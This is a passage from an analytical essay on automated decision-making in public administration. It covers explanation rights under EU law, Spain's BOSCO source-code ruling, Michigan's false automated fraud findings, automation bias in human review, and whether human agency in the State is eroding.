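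The CJEU held that a person has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. The main purpose is to let her contest the decision, so the explanation must be concise and intelligible. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets that standard. It might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. A company that relies on trade secrets must show the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much she may see. Austria was therefore wrong to exclude access to trade secrets as a general rule.

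The case was about a private company, but the same provisions bind public authorities. Under the Court's suggestion, the widow would learn that she would have qualified with 600 euros less income, which is very close to a legal reason. With a learned model, such a statement may explain a result without justifying it. For example, an applicant who learns that she would have received a grant if her postcode had been different understands the refusal and has a good argument against it.

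De Bellis's *Automated Administrative Restrictive Decisions* compares how eleven legal systems would treat a notice that gives no real reason. In her hypothetical case, a fraud-detection algorithm leads a tax authority to demand more tax and a penalty from a taxpayer whose income and payments are the same as the year before. The notice refers only to the algorithm. It would be invalid for lack of reasons in Italy, Spain and the Netherlands, and probably in the United Kingdom. In Germany and Estonia, the problem would be the lack of evidence.

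It matters whether a taxpayer objects to missing reasons or to missing evidence, because an authority can sometimes supply a reason later, while a demand without evidence fails unless the authority finds some. For accusations of fraud, objecting to the lack of evidence seems better, since explaining how an algorithm flagged someone doesn't prove that the person committed fraud.

France goes furthest in requiring authorities to describe their algorithms to the people affected. An authority must tell a person how far an algorithm contributed to the decision, which criteria it used and how it weighted them, but only if the person asks. There are exceptions, including one for preventing offences, and De Bellis concludes that the taxpayer accused of fraud would not get the source code.

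### The first person to read the file

A person who objects to a fully automated decision is asking an official to judge her case for the first time, whereas an objection to an official's decision asks for a second judgment. If she misses the deadline for objecting, an official may never judge her case at all.

In France, Germany and the Netherlands, taxpayers must ask the tax authority to reconsider before they can go to court. The Dutch authority re-examines the case on the facts at the time of the review, and may correct its reasoning. According to De Bellis, some Dutch scholars value this compulsory stage as a way of finding errors in automated decisions early. Whether it finds them depends on what the reviewer can see. Under the Spanish rules, the widow goes to the public consumer services, which do not run BOSCO and receive no reasons from it. They can collect her documents and compare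 them with the decree, but they can't tell her where the program went wrong.

If she goes to court, the judge may not need to understand the program either. The State's lawyers argued in the BOSCO case that a rejected applicant has to show only that she meets the legal conditions, not that the software malfunctioned. This is true for decisions with only one right answer, because a judge can read the decree, look at her income and find that she is entitled to the discount. But she would have to prove every condition, because she doesn't know which one she supposedly failed. A ruling in her favour would also leave the fault in the program, where it could affect other widows.

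Full automation also deprives the court of a witness. In the Pintarich case, the judges could hear from the tax officer what he had and had not considered. No employee can give such evidence about the widow's application, so the court depends on records of the data the program received and of which version was running that day. If the authority has overwritten those records, even the programmers may be unable to work out why the application was refused.

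### The right to see the source code

Source code is the text that programmers write, and for a rule-based program it contains every condition in full. The Spanish foundation Civio, which monitors public institutions, wanted to compare BOSCO's code with the law. It had already shown without the code that the program denied the discount to people who were entitled to it, as its *The Spanish National Court again rejects opening the source code* (2024) reports. In court, Civio alleged that the program treated widows incorrectly and required a consent from large families that the rules did not require.

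Civio made its request in 2018. In 2019 Spain's transparency council granted it the technical specification and test results but not the code, and two courts agreed. The courts relied partly on a government report warning that attackers could use the code to find unknown weaknesses, access applicants' data or mine cryptocurrency on the ministry's computers.

The Tribunal Supremo ruled for Civio on 11 September 2025. It accepted that copyright protects the program, but gave this little weight because the State had created the software to carry out a public task. The State could guard against misuse by imposing conditions such as a duty of confidentiality. The court also noted that disclosure makes any program's weaknesses more serious, so the security argument on its own would rule out access in every case. Outside scrutiny can also reveal weaknesses in time to fix them, and Spain had published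 the code of its Covid contact-tracing app.

The court gave several reasons why Civio's interest prevailed. BOSCO decides on a social right for people at risk of energy poverty, those it refuses are not told why, and its errors multiply automatically. No independent body supervised such programs. The government's explanation of what the program was meant to do could not show whether the code followed the decree. In the court's view, the reasons for an automated decision lie in the parameters of the code.

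Under the judgment, transparency may sometimes require disclosure of a public program's code, but this depends on a weighing of interests and is not a general right. The State's ownership of BOSCO counted in Civio's favour, whereas a private supplier's secrets might weigh more heavily against disclosure. Although Civio won, it still did not have the code at the end of 2025 and planned to seek enforcement in 2026.

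The widow herself would gain little from the file. She probably can't read it, and it contains the rule for everybody, not the income figure that the program used for her. For a learned model, the code would not even contain a condition that she could dispute. Ferrari Zumbini warns that full disclosure can overwhelm people with technical material, and that training documentation may be too long for anyone to examine thoroughly. What would help her depends on what went wrong:

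| What the widow receives | What she can do with it | What she still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| The legal reason, with her income and the limit | Check both figures and dispute either | Whether others were refused by the same mistake |
| The data held about her | Have a wrong entry corrected | Which condition she failed |
| How different data would have changed the result | See which fact mattered | Whether the rule itself is lawful |
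| The source code | Ask an expert to compare the rule with the decree | Which data the program used in her case |

The two rulings are compatible because the claimants needed different things. The CJEU thought a formula insufficient for the woman in Austria, who wanted to contest one result. The Tribunal Supremo thought an explanation insufficient for Civio, which wanted to examine a rule that applied to every applicant. It also said that the European duty to explain is not the same as a duty to hand over code. When an authority provides only explanations, people have to trust that the explanations are accurate, and the credit company's contradictory letter is a reason to want somebody who can check them.

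### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Far more serious errors occurred in Michigan, where a program accused people of fraud. The state's unemployment agency was short of money after the 2008 financial crisis. In 2010 it owed the federal government $3.8 billion, and the state auditor found that it might have overlooked millions in overpayments, according to Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (2024). The agency hired private companies to build the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS). MiDAS began to decide fraud cases by itself in October 2013 and also reviewed six years of old claims, as InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* reports.

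A federal appeals court summarized the plaintiffs' account of the procedure in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019). If the program found a discrepancy, such as wages that an employer had reported but the claimant had not, it sent a multiple-choice questionnaire to the claimant's account on the agency's website. If the claimant did not reply within ten days, the program issued a finding of fraud, and the agency demanded repayment plus a penalty of up to four times the sum. Many of these claimants had found work years before and no longer checked their accounts.

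Fraud requires an intention to deceive, and an unopened message is not evidence of intent. Carr writes that when people challenged the findings, lawyers discovered that neither the agency nor the State could produce evidence to support them. The State later acknowledged that no human had checked the computer's conclusions, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants falsely accused* (2024).

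The best-known error rate for Michigan's automated unemployment fraud findings is 93%, which according to InsuranceNewsNet covers only the findings that no human had reviewed. At the time of its report, the State had confirmed more than 20,000 false findings out of about 50,000 and was still reviewing others, so the 93% should not be applied to the total. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) gives a similar figure from the state auditor, 92%, and reports that only 8% of appeals ended with the fraud confirmed. Appeals alone would be a poor measure, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal. The agency's own review is better evidence, and it found a similarly high error rate.

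Most of the legal steps failed together. The auditor found that in 2014 the agency had not given proper notice to the people it accused, so they could not appeal in time. The agency then took money from their wages and tax refunds. Some lost their homes or went bankrupt, and Carr reports that some still fail credit checks.

Michigan continued to collect money after the automatic fraud findings ended in 2015. On 11 January 2017 a federal judge ordered the State to suspend all collection from thousands of people accused of fraud. Despite the order, six days later the agency took 212.57 dollars from the pay of Jason Doss, a Ford worker accused of fraud, and it took almost 200 dollars more in each of the next two instalments. By then it had collected over 14,000 dollars from his pay, Bridge Michigan found. The last deduction came a day after the State settled a federal lawsuit by agreeing to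 reform its fraud procedures.

### Who paid

Grant Bauserman and other claimants sued the agency in state court in 2015. Michigan argued that it owed them no compensation, but in summer 2022 the state's Supreme Court held that they could recover money from the state (Michigan Public, 2022). That October the attorney general, Dana Nessel, agreed to settle for $20 million. The Michigan Attorney General's *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud* (2022) presents this as fair compensation for people their government had falsely accused. A judge gave final approval in January 2024, more than ten years after the first automatic findings.

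Claimants also sued individual officials and software companies in the federal courts. In *Cahoo*, the appeals court refused at an early stage to grant the officials immunity from the claim that they had denied people a fair procedure, so officials are not automatically protected when a program issues the findings. But that lawsuit has not led to any comparable payment. The officials and companies were not parties to the Bauserman settlement, which Michigan's taxpayers paid for.

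Most of the people accused received nothing from the settlement. It covered only those whose money the State had first taken on or after 9 March 2015, because the law allowed six months to bring a claim against the State and the lawsuit began that September. About 40,000 people had been accused, but the list of eligible claimants contained about 8,100 names, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. Carr puts the number of plaintiffs at about 3,000. Divided among 8,100 people, the 20 million dollar settlement comes to less than 2,500 dollars each before lawyers' fees, though the State had separately refunded money to some people.

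### Appeals, collective claims and audits

In an individual appeal, somebody looks at the particular person's facts. It is also the only available remedy that the widow can start by herself. But the people who need to appeal are often the least able to do so. If a program wrongly accuses 40,000 people and one in ten of them appeals and wins, 36,000 wrong decisions remain in force. The authority can also give way in each case and keep using the program, as the Australian government did for a time after tribunal rulings against Robodebt.

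A collective claim lets many people challenge a shared fault before one court. This suits automated decisions because the same rule has usually produced all the errors, so nobody has to examine the reasoning of thousands of officials. Together, claimants can also pay for lawyers and experts whom none of them could afford alone. In Michigan, however, a collective claim took over eight years, and the deadline excluded most of the people it might have helped. Not every country allows such claims, and De Bellis finds that legal systems differ significantly on whether groups and associations may sue.

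Auditors can examine a program before anyone has complained, and can find errors in people's favour as well as against them. They may look at the code, the data and a sample of decisions, including those that recipients gave up contesting. Civio's request was in effect an attempt to audit a program from outside. But auditors usually cannot cancel a decision or pay anybody back. Michigan's auditor reported the faulty notices in 2016, after the automatic findings had stopped and many deadlines had passed.

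The Michigan claimants won, but a remedy after the event was not enough, because a refund does not restore a house that someone has lost in the meantime. Later correction may be adequate for small overcharges that an authority can repay quickly. Where a decision stops a person's income or accuses her of fraud, it would be better to postpone collection until she has actually received the notice and had a chance to answer it.

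Automation can also make it easier to find everyone affected by a mistake, though these remedies rarely use this advantage. If an official misunderstands a rule, it may be impossible to find all the resulting mistakes among thousands of files, but a program with proper records leaves a list of the cases affected. Once the widow in Zaragoza has shown that BOSCO counted her late husband's wages, the ministry could search for every other refusal based on the same error and correct them without waiting for appeals. Michigan eventually reviewed its findings in this way under pressure from lawsuits. If the law required agencies to do this after the first successful appeal, most people would not have to contest the decision.

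## Does adding a human check restore human judgement?

The widow in Zaragoza reaches a person only if she contests the refusal. Many laws involve a person earlier by requiring an official to approve a program's result before it takes effect. Whether this helps depends on what the official does.

Suppose a program at a rent support office recommends granting or refusing each application, and a caseworker must confirm or change the recommendation. Her involvement is *nominal* if she confirms whatever the screen shows. *Meaningful human involvement* requires her to have the authority, information and time to reach a different result. The applicant can't tell which kind of review he got, because the letter looks the same either way.

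The main danger is automation bias, in which a caseworker follows a wrong recommendation or misses a problem because the program didn't flag it. Some people have the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, and reject good advice because it comes from a machine. So a reviewer who often overrules the program isn't necessarily a good one.

### What makes a review meaningful

The EU's data protection authorities wrote in 2017 that human involvement must be more than a "token review", as Rijo recounts in *Explaining automated decision-making* (2026). Britain's regulator has since tried to spell out what that means, in draft guidance entitled ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). Applied to the rent office, it comes to this:

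- The caseworker must have the authority to change the result, and must look at it while a change is still possible.
- She must consider the relevant data and factors behind the recommendation.
- She needs enough training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks.
- She must do all this for every decision. Spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked decisions go out with no human involvement.
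- The office should keep a record of how she took part.

The list leaves out how long she has for each file. In *Human rights in the loop*, Crick (2026) adds that a reviewer needs the permission and practical power to act on her own judgement in the time available. Crick, a scientific adviser to the British government writing in a personal capacity, was responding to a parliamentary committee's statement that "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough".

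Dutch guidance from July 2025 goes further, saying reviewers must consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm did not use, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. For example, if the program has no field for the letter from the cook whose son needs dialysis, a caseworker who rechecks only the program's data will reach the same answer as the program.

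Under the British draft, designing a system does not count as human involvement, because it happens long before anyone submits an application. Yet if a system only applies a simple rule that a person set in advance, such as which payment cards a shop accepts, the ICO considers that the person made the decision. That is close to Bull's argument of 1964. The draft doesn't make clear how complicated a benefit rule can become before its author is too remote from the case to count as the decision-maker.

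It is easy to give reviewers authority on paper, so it helps to look at how often they use it. The Dutch regulator's 2025 draft required reviewers to overrule the algorithm when the case warrants it, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). A caseworker who handles 200 files a day for 200 days a year reviews 40,000 recommendations. Even if the program is right 99.9% of the time, about 40 of those recommendations are wrong, and a caseworker who never departs from the program has missed all of them.

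Between March 2025 and January 2026, the ICO spoke with 30 employers about automated recruitment. It found that many were probably taking solely automated decisions without realising it, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*.

Regulators have also begun to check whether a claimed human review took place. In August 2026 the Dutch authority announced a fine of 824,990,000 euros against Uber. It found that between 2018 and 2022 software had blocked drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low ratings, with a "complete absence of human intervention", in the words of a statement by the French regulator CNIL, *Automated decisions* (2026). Uber replied that its policies include human reviews and that it never automated permanent deactivations, Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver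 suspensions*. Uber has appealed. The case is unlikely to settle how thorough a review must be, because the dispute is about whether anyone reviewed the decisions at all.

### When the score has already decided

A caseworker might have full authority and still follow the program almost every time. The EU Court of Justice dealt with a similar pattern in *Schufa* (Case C‑634/21, 2023). A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from Schufa. Schufa told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its business partners, not Schufa, made the decisions.

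The Court treated the score itself as a decision because the bank draws strongly on it. The German court found that a bank refuses the loan "in almost all cases" if the score is too low. The Court also wanted to ensure that the woman could get an explanation. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, Schufa would not owe her an explanation of an automated decision, and the bank couldn't give her one because it generally doesn't know how Schufa calculates the score.

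The same reasoning could apply to a public authority. If a central agency sends the rent office a fraud score, and the office refuses nearly everyone whose score is bad, the score probably counts as a decision. It then needs a legal basis with safeguards, even though a caseworker signs each refusal. The Dutch finance ministry raised this problem with the data protection authority in April 2024, soon after the judgment, when it asked about programs that select tax returns and benefit applications. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024) answers that request.

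The judgment makes the legal status of a score depend on how its recipient uses it. Nathan Genicot points out in Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) that the same score could be a decision if one bank treats it as the only criterion, but not if another weighs it with other facts. Schufa must inform people before it processes their data, when it cannot yet know how each recipient will use the score. Genicot suggests treating all credit agency scores as decisions. American law already requires agencies to disclose scores and the main factors behind them, however the scores are later used.

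That would work for credit agencies, but it would be too blunt for public administration, where a score may only determine which file an official opens first. There it is better to look at actual practice, provided that nobody treats the rate of agreement as proof. A caseworker who follows the program in 98 of 100 cases may be deferring to it, or she may have read every file and found the program right 98 times. An observer can tell which only from the cases where the program is wrong.

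### What the authority must know about its program

Some British decisions fall outside the safeguards for automated decisions because a human was meaningfully involved. For these, Huq relies on an older common law duty, which requires a public authority to take reasonable steps to obtain the information it needs for its decision.

The duty takes its name from *Tameside*, a 1970s case about schools. A newly elected council wanted to keep its grammar schools, which meant selecting pupils for them quickly. The education minister thought this unworkable, partly because teachers had threatened not to cooperate, and ordered the council to carry out an earlier plan for comprehensive schools. Lord Diplock considered whether the minister had asked himself the right question and then taken reasonable steps to answer it. The minister knew about the threat but had not found out whether the council could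 make a reasonably satisfactory selection without the teachers.

Huq extends this reasoning to recommendations from AI systems. If a recommendation materially influences the decision, the authority should inquire into the system as well as the facts of the case. Suppose a machine-learning model rates a tenant's hardship as low. The rent office would need to know whether the model is suitable for assessing hardship and how reliable it is, including for tenants whose income changes every month. The more the office relies on the model, the more it should find out about it.

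How much difference this would make depends on how strictly courts apply it. Courts now intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought its inquiries sufficient. Paul Craig, whose textbook Huq discusses, doubts that this is enough and suggests closer review where AI threatens fundamental rights or other important interests. Huq would keep the existing standard, because information about a system's reliability can become so central that deciding without it is irrational. An office that never tested its model would probably lose under either approach. An office that ran a small, poorly designed test might win under Huq's approach but not under Craig's.

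The duty suits automated advice well because it falls on the authority. A caseworker can't test a model while handling cases, but the authority can test it before buying it. However, *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026), a study of language models in child welfare work, warns that restrictive procurement contracts can make it hard for staff to find out about the model they use. On Huq's argument, an authority that agreed to such a contract would have a weak excuse for not knowing about the model.

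### What experiments have found

An early series of experiments found a more complicated pattern than the term "automation bias" suggests. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021) asked people in the Netherlands to make a hypothetical decision about teachers' contracts. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance, from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other evidence that contradicted it.

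In the first two experiments, with 605 and 904 participants, people did not follow the algorithm's advice more than the human expert's. In the second, however, participants were more likely to follow a negative prediction when it matched a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic group, whether the advice came from an algorithm or a human. This is called *selective adherence*.

The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, again found no automation bias, and this time no selective adherence either. The researchers suggest that the officials were unusually alert because the Dutch childcare benefits scandal had broken shortly before. In that scandal, authorities relying partly on a discriminatory algorithm had wrongly pursued parents for fraud. The result is encouraging, but it may not hold for the same officials five years later. Finding that people trust an algorithm no more than an expert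 also doesn't rule out that they trust both too much.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), by Lauren Kahn, Michael Horowitz and Laura Resnick Samotin, reports a more recent test, with 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point. In May 2025, the cadets identified a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. They were less prone to automation bias than 702 members of the public of similar age and education who had done the same task earlier.

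The difference may be due to West Point teaching its students about AI and about decisions with serious consequences, though the researchers say they cannot prove this. The cadets were also volunteers, 236 of the 529 invited, and worked on one hypothetical task. A benefits official reviews similar screens all day and makes decisions that affect real people.

Most research on officials who use language models examines whether the models improve their work, not whether a human check restores human judgement. *Assessing Generative AI Value in a Public Sector Context* (Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) reports a pre-registered experiment at Ireland's central bank. Staff with a generative AI tool gave better answers on document tasks but worse ones on data analysis, even though they were free to correct the tool. The child welfare study found that language models could not reproduce how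 caseworkers reach decisions through repeated discussion and set procedures, though the practitioners on the research team valued the models for picking out important signals in case documents.

None of these studies measured how often officials catch a language model's mistakes in real benefit files. For AI more generally, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds evidence of automation bias in assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis. The size and persistence of the bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and whether users are accountable for the result. This variation fits the mixed results better than the claim that people always defer to machines or the claim that trained officials do not.

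Improving a program reduces the number of errors but can also make the reviewer worse at finding those that remain. If the program has been right 500 times in a row, reading file 501 carefully feels like wasted effort. Kahn and colleagues cite Lyell and Coiera's review of earlier research, in which participants made significantly more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied.

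### Two hundred files a day

If the caseworker at the rent office worked her eight-hour day without stopping, she would have 2 minutes and 24 seconds for each of her 200 files. Breaks, meetings and phone calls take an hour and a half, which leaves 117 seconds per file. In that time she has to open the file, read the application and any letters, compare them with the recommendation and record her view.

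If a proper review takes 12 minutes, 200 files take 2,400 minutes, which is more than six caseworkers can manage in a day. The office could hire enough caseworkers, but it probably bought the program to avoid that. With one caseworker, it has to choose between checking every file briefly and checking a few properly.

Suppose the program gets 2% of cases wrong, or four files a day, and that a hurried reading catches one error in four while a 12-minute review catches them all. The caseworker can review 32 files properly in 390 minutes. These rates are invented, but they illustrate the choice between reading many files hurriedly and reviewing fewer properly.

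| What the caseworker reads | Time per file | Errors found, out of four a day |
|---|---|---|
| All 200 files | just under 2 minutes | 1 |
| 32 files chosen at random | 12 minutes | 0.64 on average |
| 32 files chosen by a filter that picks up three of the four errors | 12 minutes | 3 |

With a good filter, the caseworker finds three times as many errors by reading fewer files. The law may nevertheless encourage a brief look at every file. Under the British draft, the 168 files that nobody opens are fully automated decisions, and the office must provide the safeguards for them. If the caseworker glances at all 200, the office may be tempted to declare that a human decided each one, because a signature on every file looks better in an audit. That would be wrong under the draft's criteria, since she can seldom consider the relevant data in two minutes.

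As with the German tax filter, the office would also have to reserve some of the 32 places for randomly chosen files to find out what the filter misses.

### Does a required signature make matters worse?

Some critics think requiring a human check can do harm. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents from around the world: 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about two controversial kinds of risk assessment in the United States. Green concludes that the vast majority of research suggests people cannot reliably perform the oversight these documents expect of them.

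The harm then arises in two ways. First, a legislature that would never let a faulty program refuse benefits on its own may accept it once an official has to sign, so the rule makes the program look legitimate without correcting it. Second, when something goes wrong, the agency and the supplier can blame the official. The caseworker with 117 seconds per file would answer for a mistake that others built into the program, much like the Finnish "process owners". The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the British parliamentary report to which Crick was responding, makes the related complaint that powerful technology companies have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems.

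The argument about blame is convincing, but the claim about what people can do is too sweeping. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) studied staff at an American child maltreatment hotline who used a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. A technical fault sometimes caused the software to display wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. Experienced workers made these decisions in real cases, so the result is more relevant to public offices than most laboratory findings.

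The hotline staff could form their own view because they knew what the caller had said and could look at the family's records. The rent office may not give its caseworkers comparable information. If the hotline staff had seen only the score, they could not have noticed the fault. The same study cites earlier findings that time pressure can increase reliance on automated advice and that having to account for one's decisions reduces it. An office could therefore have the caseworker note her own view before the recommendation appears, give her fewer files, and ask her to justify agreement as well as disagreement.

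Green would let agencies use algorithms with human review, but only after they justify the system in writing, with evidence that the planned review works, and obtain public approval. The hotline study is compatible with this proposal because it shows review working in one place under particular conditions. It remains disputed who must prove that review works. Most of the laws that require a human check assume that it does, whereas Green would make the agency show this first. His approach seems right for decisions that can take away someone's home, and the proof need not be expensive. The agency could add a few files with known errors to each caseworker's pile and count how many the caseworker finds, much as airports insert images of weapons into luggage scans.

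Even a caseworker who overlooks nothing in her files will miss errors in the rule itself. If the office's guidelines wrongly count a child's grant as income, the program will apply them correctly and she will confirm the result because it follows the guidelines. More time per file would not help. Somebody has to compare the guidelines with the statute, and the caseworker's signature should not make her responsible for that. She can fairly be held responsible for overlooking a letter about dialysis, but only if the office recorded how many files it gave her that day.

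## Is human agency in the State being eroded?

The caseworker who has 117 seconds for each file still counts as a human decision-maker, although she decides very little. Counting the people who take part in public decisions is therefore a poor way to find out whether people are losing agency in the State. They could lose several different things:

- an official's judgement in the single case, such as seeing that a letter about dialysis matters
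- a citizen's standing to get an answer from a person who is responsible for giving one
- elected bodies' control of the rules
- officials' ability to refuse an unlawful order

One reform can affect these differently. Automatic tax assessment in Germany removes the official's judgement from about one income tax case in six. But taxpayers can still bring in an official by filling in the free-text field or objecting. A program may also apply parliament's rules more closely than thousands of clerks did.

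### Has agency only moved?

On an optimistic view, people in the State have as much agency as before but use it earlier. The argument's premises are that people have chosen whatever the program does and that having agency means choosing what happens. Bull said much the same in 1964, and the shift from caseworkers to system designers that Bovens and Zouridis described in Dutch agencies seems to support this view. Burchardt similarly remarks that States' loss of power over customary law would be self-inflicted, and adds that they would gain technical advantages in return.

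The first premise is roughly true of a program that applies written rules, but less true of a learned model, as in Idaho, where nobody chose to give people with greater needs smaller budgets. The second premise causes more trouble, because choosing a rule and judging a case are different abilities. Suppose 12 people who specify and maintain a program replace 300 caseworkers. Each of the 12 has far more influence than any caseworker had, but none can respond to a fact they did not foresee when they wrote the rules.

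It also matters whether the people who choose to automate are the ones who live with the result. If a minister dismisses the caseworkers, a successor ten years later may inherit an office that cannot decide anything without its supplier, a loss the successor did not choose.

### Judgement in the single case

Smuha warns that automation can turn legality into legalism, in which an authority applies a rule without regard to its purpose. To prevent this, designers would have to foresee every situation, and they can't. But one of her examples, the Dutch childcare scandal, began when people chose a harsh reading of the law. Under the tax authority's "all or nothing" approach, parents had to repay the whole year's allowance if they could not prove the hours of care or their own contribution, even if they had acted in good faith. A mother who had received 9,000 euros but could not prove that she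 had paid 300 euros herself would owe all 9,000.

So officials can stop using their judgement even when no computer is involved. Relying on their judgement also has drawbacks. Indiana automated its welfare checks after two employees committed fraud, and Smuha accepts that writing rules into software may deter officials from breaking the law.

How much people lose therefore depends on the case. An official would probably have reached the same figure as the program on the Freiburg nurse's tax return, but one who read the cook's letter might have saved her home. The loss is small if unusual cases reliably reach a person. Officials' judgment may also weaken more slowly, through lack of practice. New officials used to learn on simple files, and if programs decide all of those, they may face their first hardship case without having handled any ordinary ones.

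### An answer from a person

*A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) retells a story from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, could not get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The error came to light only when one conscientious person looked into it.

Stories like this make a right to a human decision attractive. European data protection law contains a version of this right, and American law has taken tentative steps toward one. In 2016 the Supreme Court of Wisconsin held that a computer-generated risk score may not be the determining factor in deciding whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community.

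Huq, a law professor in Chicago, nevertheless argues against a general right of this kind. He is concerned with machine learning in areas such as welfare, hiring and bail, where there are many similar decisions and enough past data for good predictions. He considers four possible grounds for the right:

- People might decide more accurately across the whole population.
- The person concerned has an interest in taking part and in hearing reasons.
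- The State should act on reasons and treat people as individuals.
- Machine decisions might have harmful effects on society beyond the person concerned.

He concludes that none of these justifies a general right to a human decision. He also thinks the line between human and machine decisions is less sharp than it looks, because people are involved in both, but at different stages.

Machines can make more accurate decisions than people. In 2018 the city of Flint, Michigan, stopped using a highly effective machine-learning model that identified defective water pipes. Under pressure from residents, the city returned to human decisions, which found far fewer defective pipes. This is good evidence that distrust of machines can lead to worse decisions, but weaker evidence about cases where the person concerned may have relevant information that the model lacks.

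Huq would instead give people a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which they could enforce in court. In statistics, a prediction is well calibrated if events happen about as often as predicted. If a model gives each of 1,000 tenants a 20% chance of falling behind with the rent, about 200 should do so. Suppose exactly 200 do, including only 40 of the 400 single parents. The model is accurate for the tenants as a whole, but its prediction for single parents is twice their actual rate of 10%. A court would therefore have to decide for which groups the model must be accurate. Huq also intends the right to deal with discrimination, privacy and fair procedure, so it would have to cover more than the overall average.

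This right is useful against a bad predictive model, but many public decisions are not predictions. Whether the widow in Zaragoza earned less than the limit is a question of fact, and she is entitled to the correct answer. Even a well-calibrated model would not have been enough for Taylor, because a check that is right about 99 people in 100 may still be wrong about her. She needed someone who would look at her file and could correct it.

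That points to a narrower right than the one Huq rejects. A program could make the first decision, but if anyone objects, a person with the power to change it must answer them before anyone loses their home or income because of it. A chatbot's reply does not satisfy this right unless someone at the authority is responsible for what happens next.

### Parliament's control of the rules

Elected bodies may gain control through automation. If parliament sets an income limit, 300 caseworkers may apply it slightly differently, while a program applies one version to everybody. Coglianese and Lehr's comparison of learned models with measuring instruments also supports a less worried view of human agency. The police can prove that a speed camera is accurate without explaining the physics of radar, and an authority might similarly give an adequate reason for a decision by explaining what its model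 is for and showing that it works.

Bateman (2019), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making and Legality*, sees more legal risk. In his account, public law assumes that whoever exercises a statutory power can understand the complexities of the law and respond to changing circumstances, and that someone can give clear reasons for the result.

Jebari and Hultin Rosenberg (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and democratic legitimacy*, also think that accuracy and efficiency are not enough. They start from an influential theory that requires a decision to serve the democratic lawmaker's ends and to rest on publicly accessible reasons that fit those ends.

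Suppose parliament funds home insulation to save energy, and a machine-learning model refuses most applicants from one district because earlier applicants there often abandoned the work. The refusals may even save more energy per euro, as parliament wanted. But if nobody knows that applicants were refused because of their district, parliament cannot object. Its control depends on knowing the rule as well as getting the result it asked for.

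Legislators can control an authority without understanding everything it does. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, looks at how American law deals with agencies that know more than Congress or the courts. A court may be unable to judge whether an agency's technical conclusion is correct, but it can check that the agency considered the evidence and gave its true reasons, not ones it thought of afterwards. Caputo suggests similar checks for AI systems that help govern AI, and would leave some decisions, such as those on critical risk thresholds, largely to humans.

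The reasons a language model gives may not match how it reached its answer, so the requirement of true reasons is hard to apply to it. Caputo hopes that research into how models work internally will eventually give people more insight into models than they have into officials. Until it does, a parliament has better control over a rule-based program whose conditions it can read than over a language model.

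Money also affects control. Burchardt notes that many smaller States lack the resources and expertise to regulate digital technology. A parliament in such a State may be free to change the rules of a benefits program but have nobody who can explain what the program currently does.

### Officials who refuse

A government usually needs many people to carry out an unlawful order, and any of them can object. German federal civil servants must report doubts about an order's lawfulness to their superior and, if the superior insists, to the next superior up. They must normally obey an order confirmed at that level, unless it violates human dignity or would clearly make them commit an offence. Officials can also delay, resign or talk to a journalist. A program that issues benefit decisions normally does none of these things.

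Suppose a ministry unlawfully orders its staff to stop paying benefits to a religious minority, and each official has a 1% chance of refusing or raising the alarm, independently of the others. With 500 caseworkers, the chance that at least one will is about 99.3%. If three people can instead carry out the order by changing a program, the chance is about 3%. The 1% is invented, and real officials influence one another, but an order that depends on fewer people has fewer chances of meeting resistance.

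There are also arguments against the view that human agency is being eroded. A programmer who refuses to carry out an order can delay it for everyone affected, while a caseworker who refuses can protect only the people whose cases she handles. A log of changes to the program may also be better evidence than a manager's spoken instruction. Nor does having human staff guarantee that an unlawful scheme will be stopped. Lawyers warned in 2014 that Robodebt's income averaging was inconsistent with the legislation, but the scheme went ahead.

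Of the four abilities, the ability to refuse orders is the hardest to restore by improving the software. Somebody would have to decide which orders the program should refuse, and a government planning to break the law would want to make that decision itself. A statute requiring someone outside the ministry to approve each change to the rules might be a better substitute, because that person could still refuse.

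### A State that no longer needs its citizens

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) treat officials' ability to refuse as part of a much larger argument about why States serve their people. States do so partly because people vote, but they have also needed people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars, which gave governments a reason to educate them and extend their rights. Even a dictator needs police officers willing to obey.

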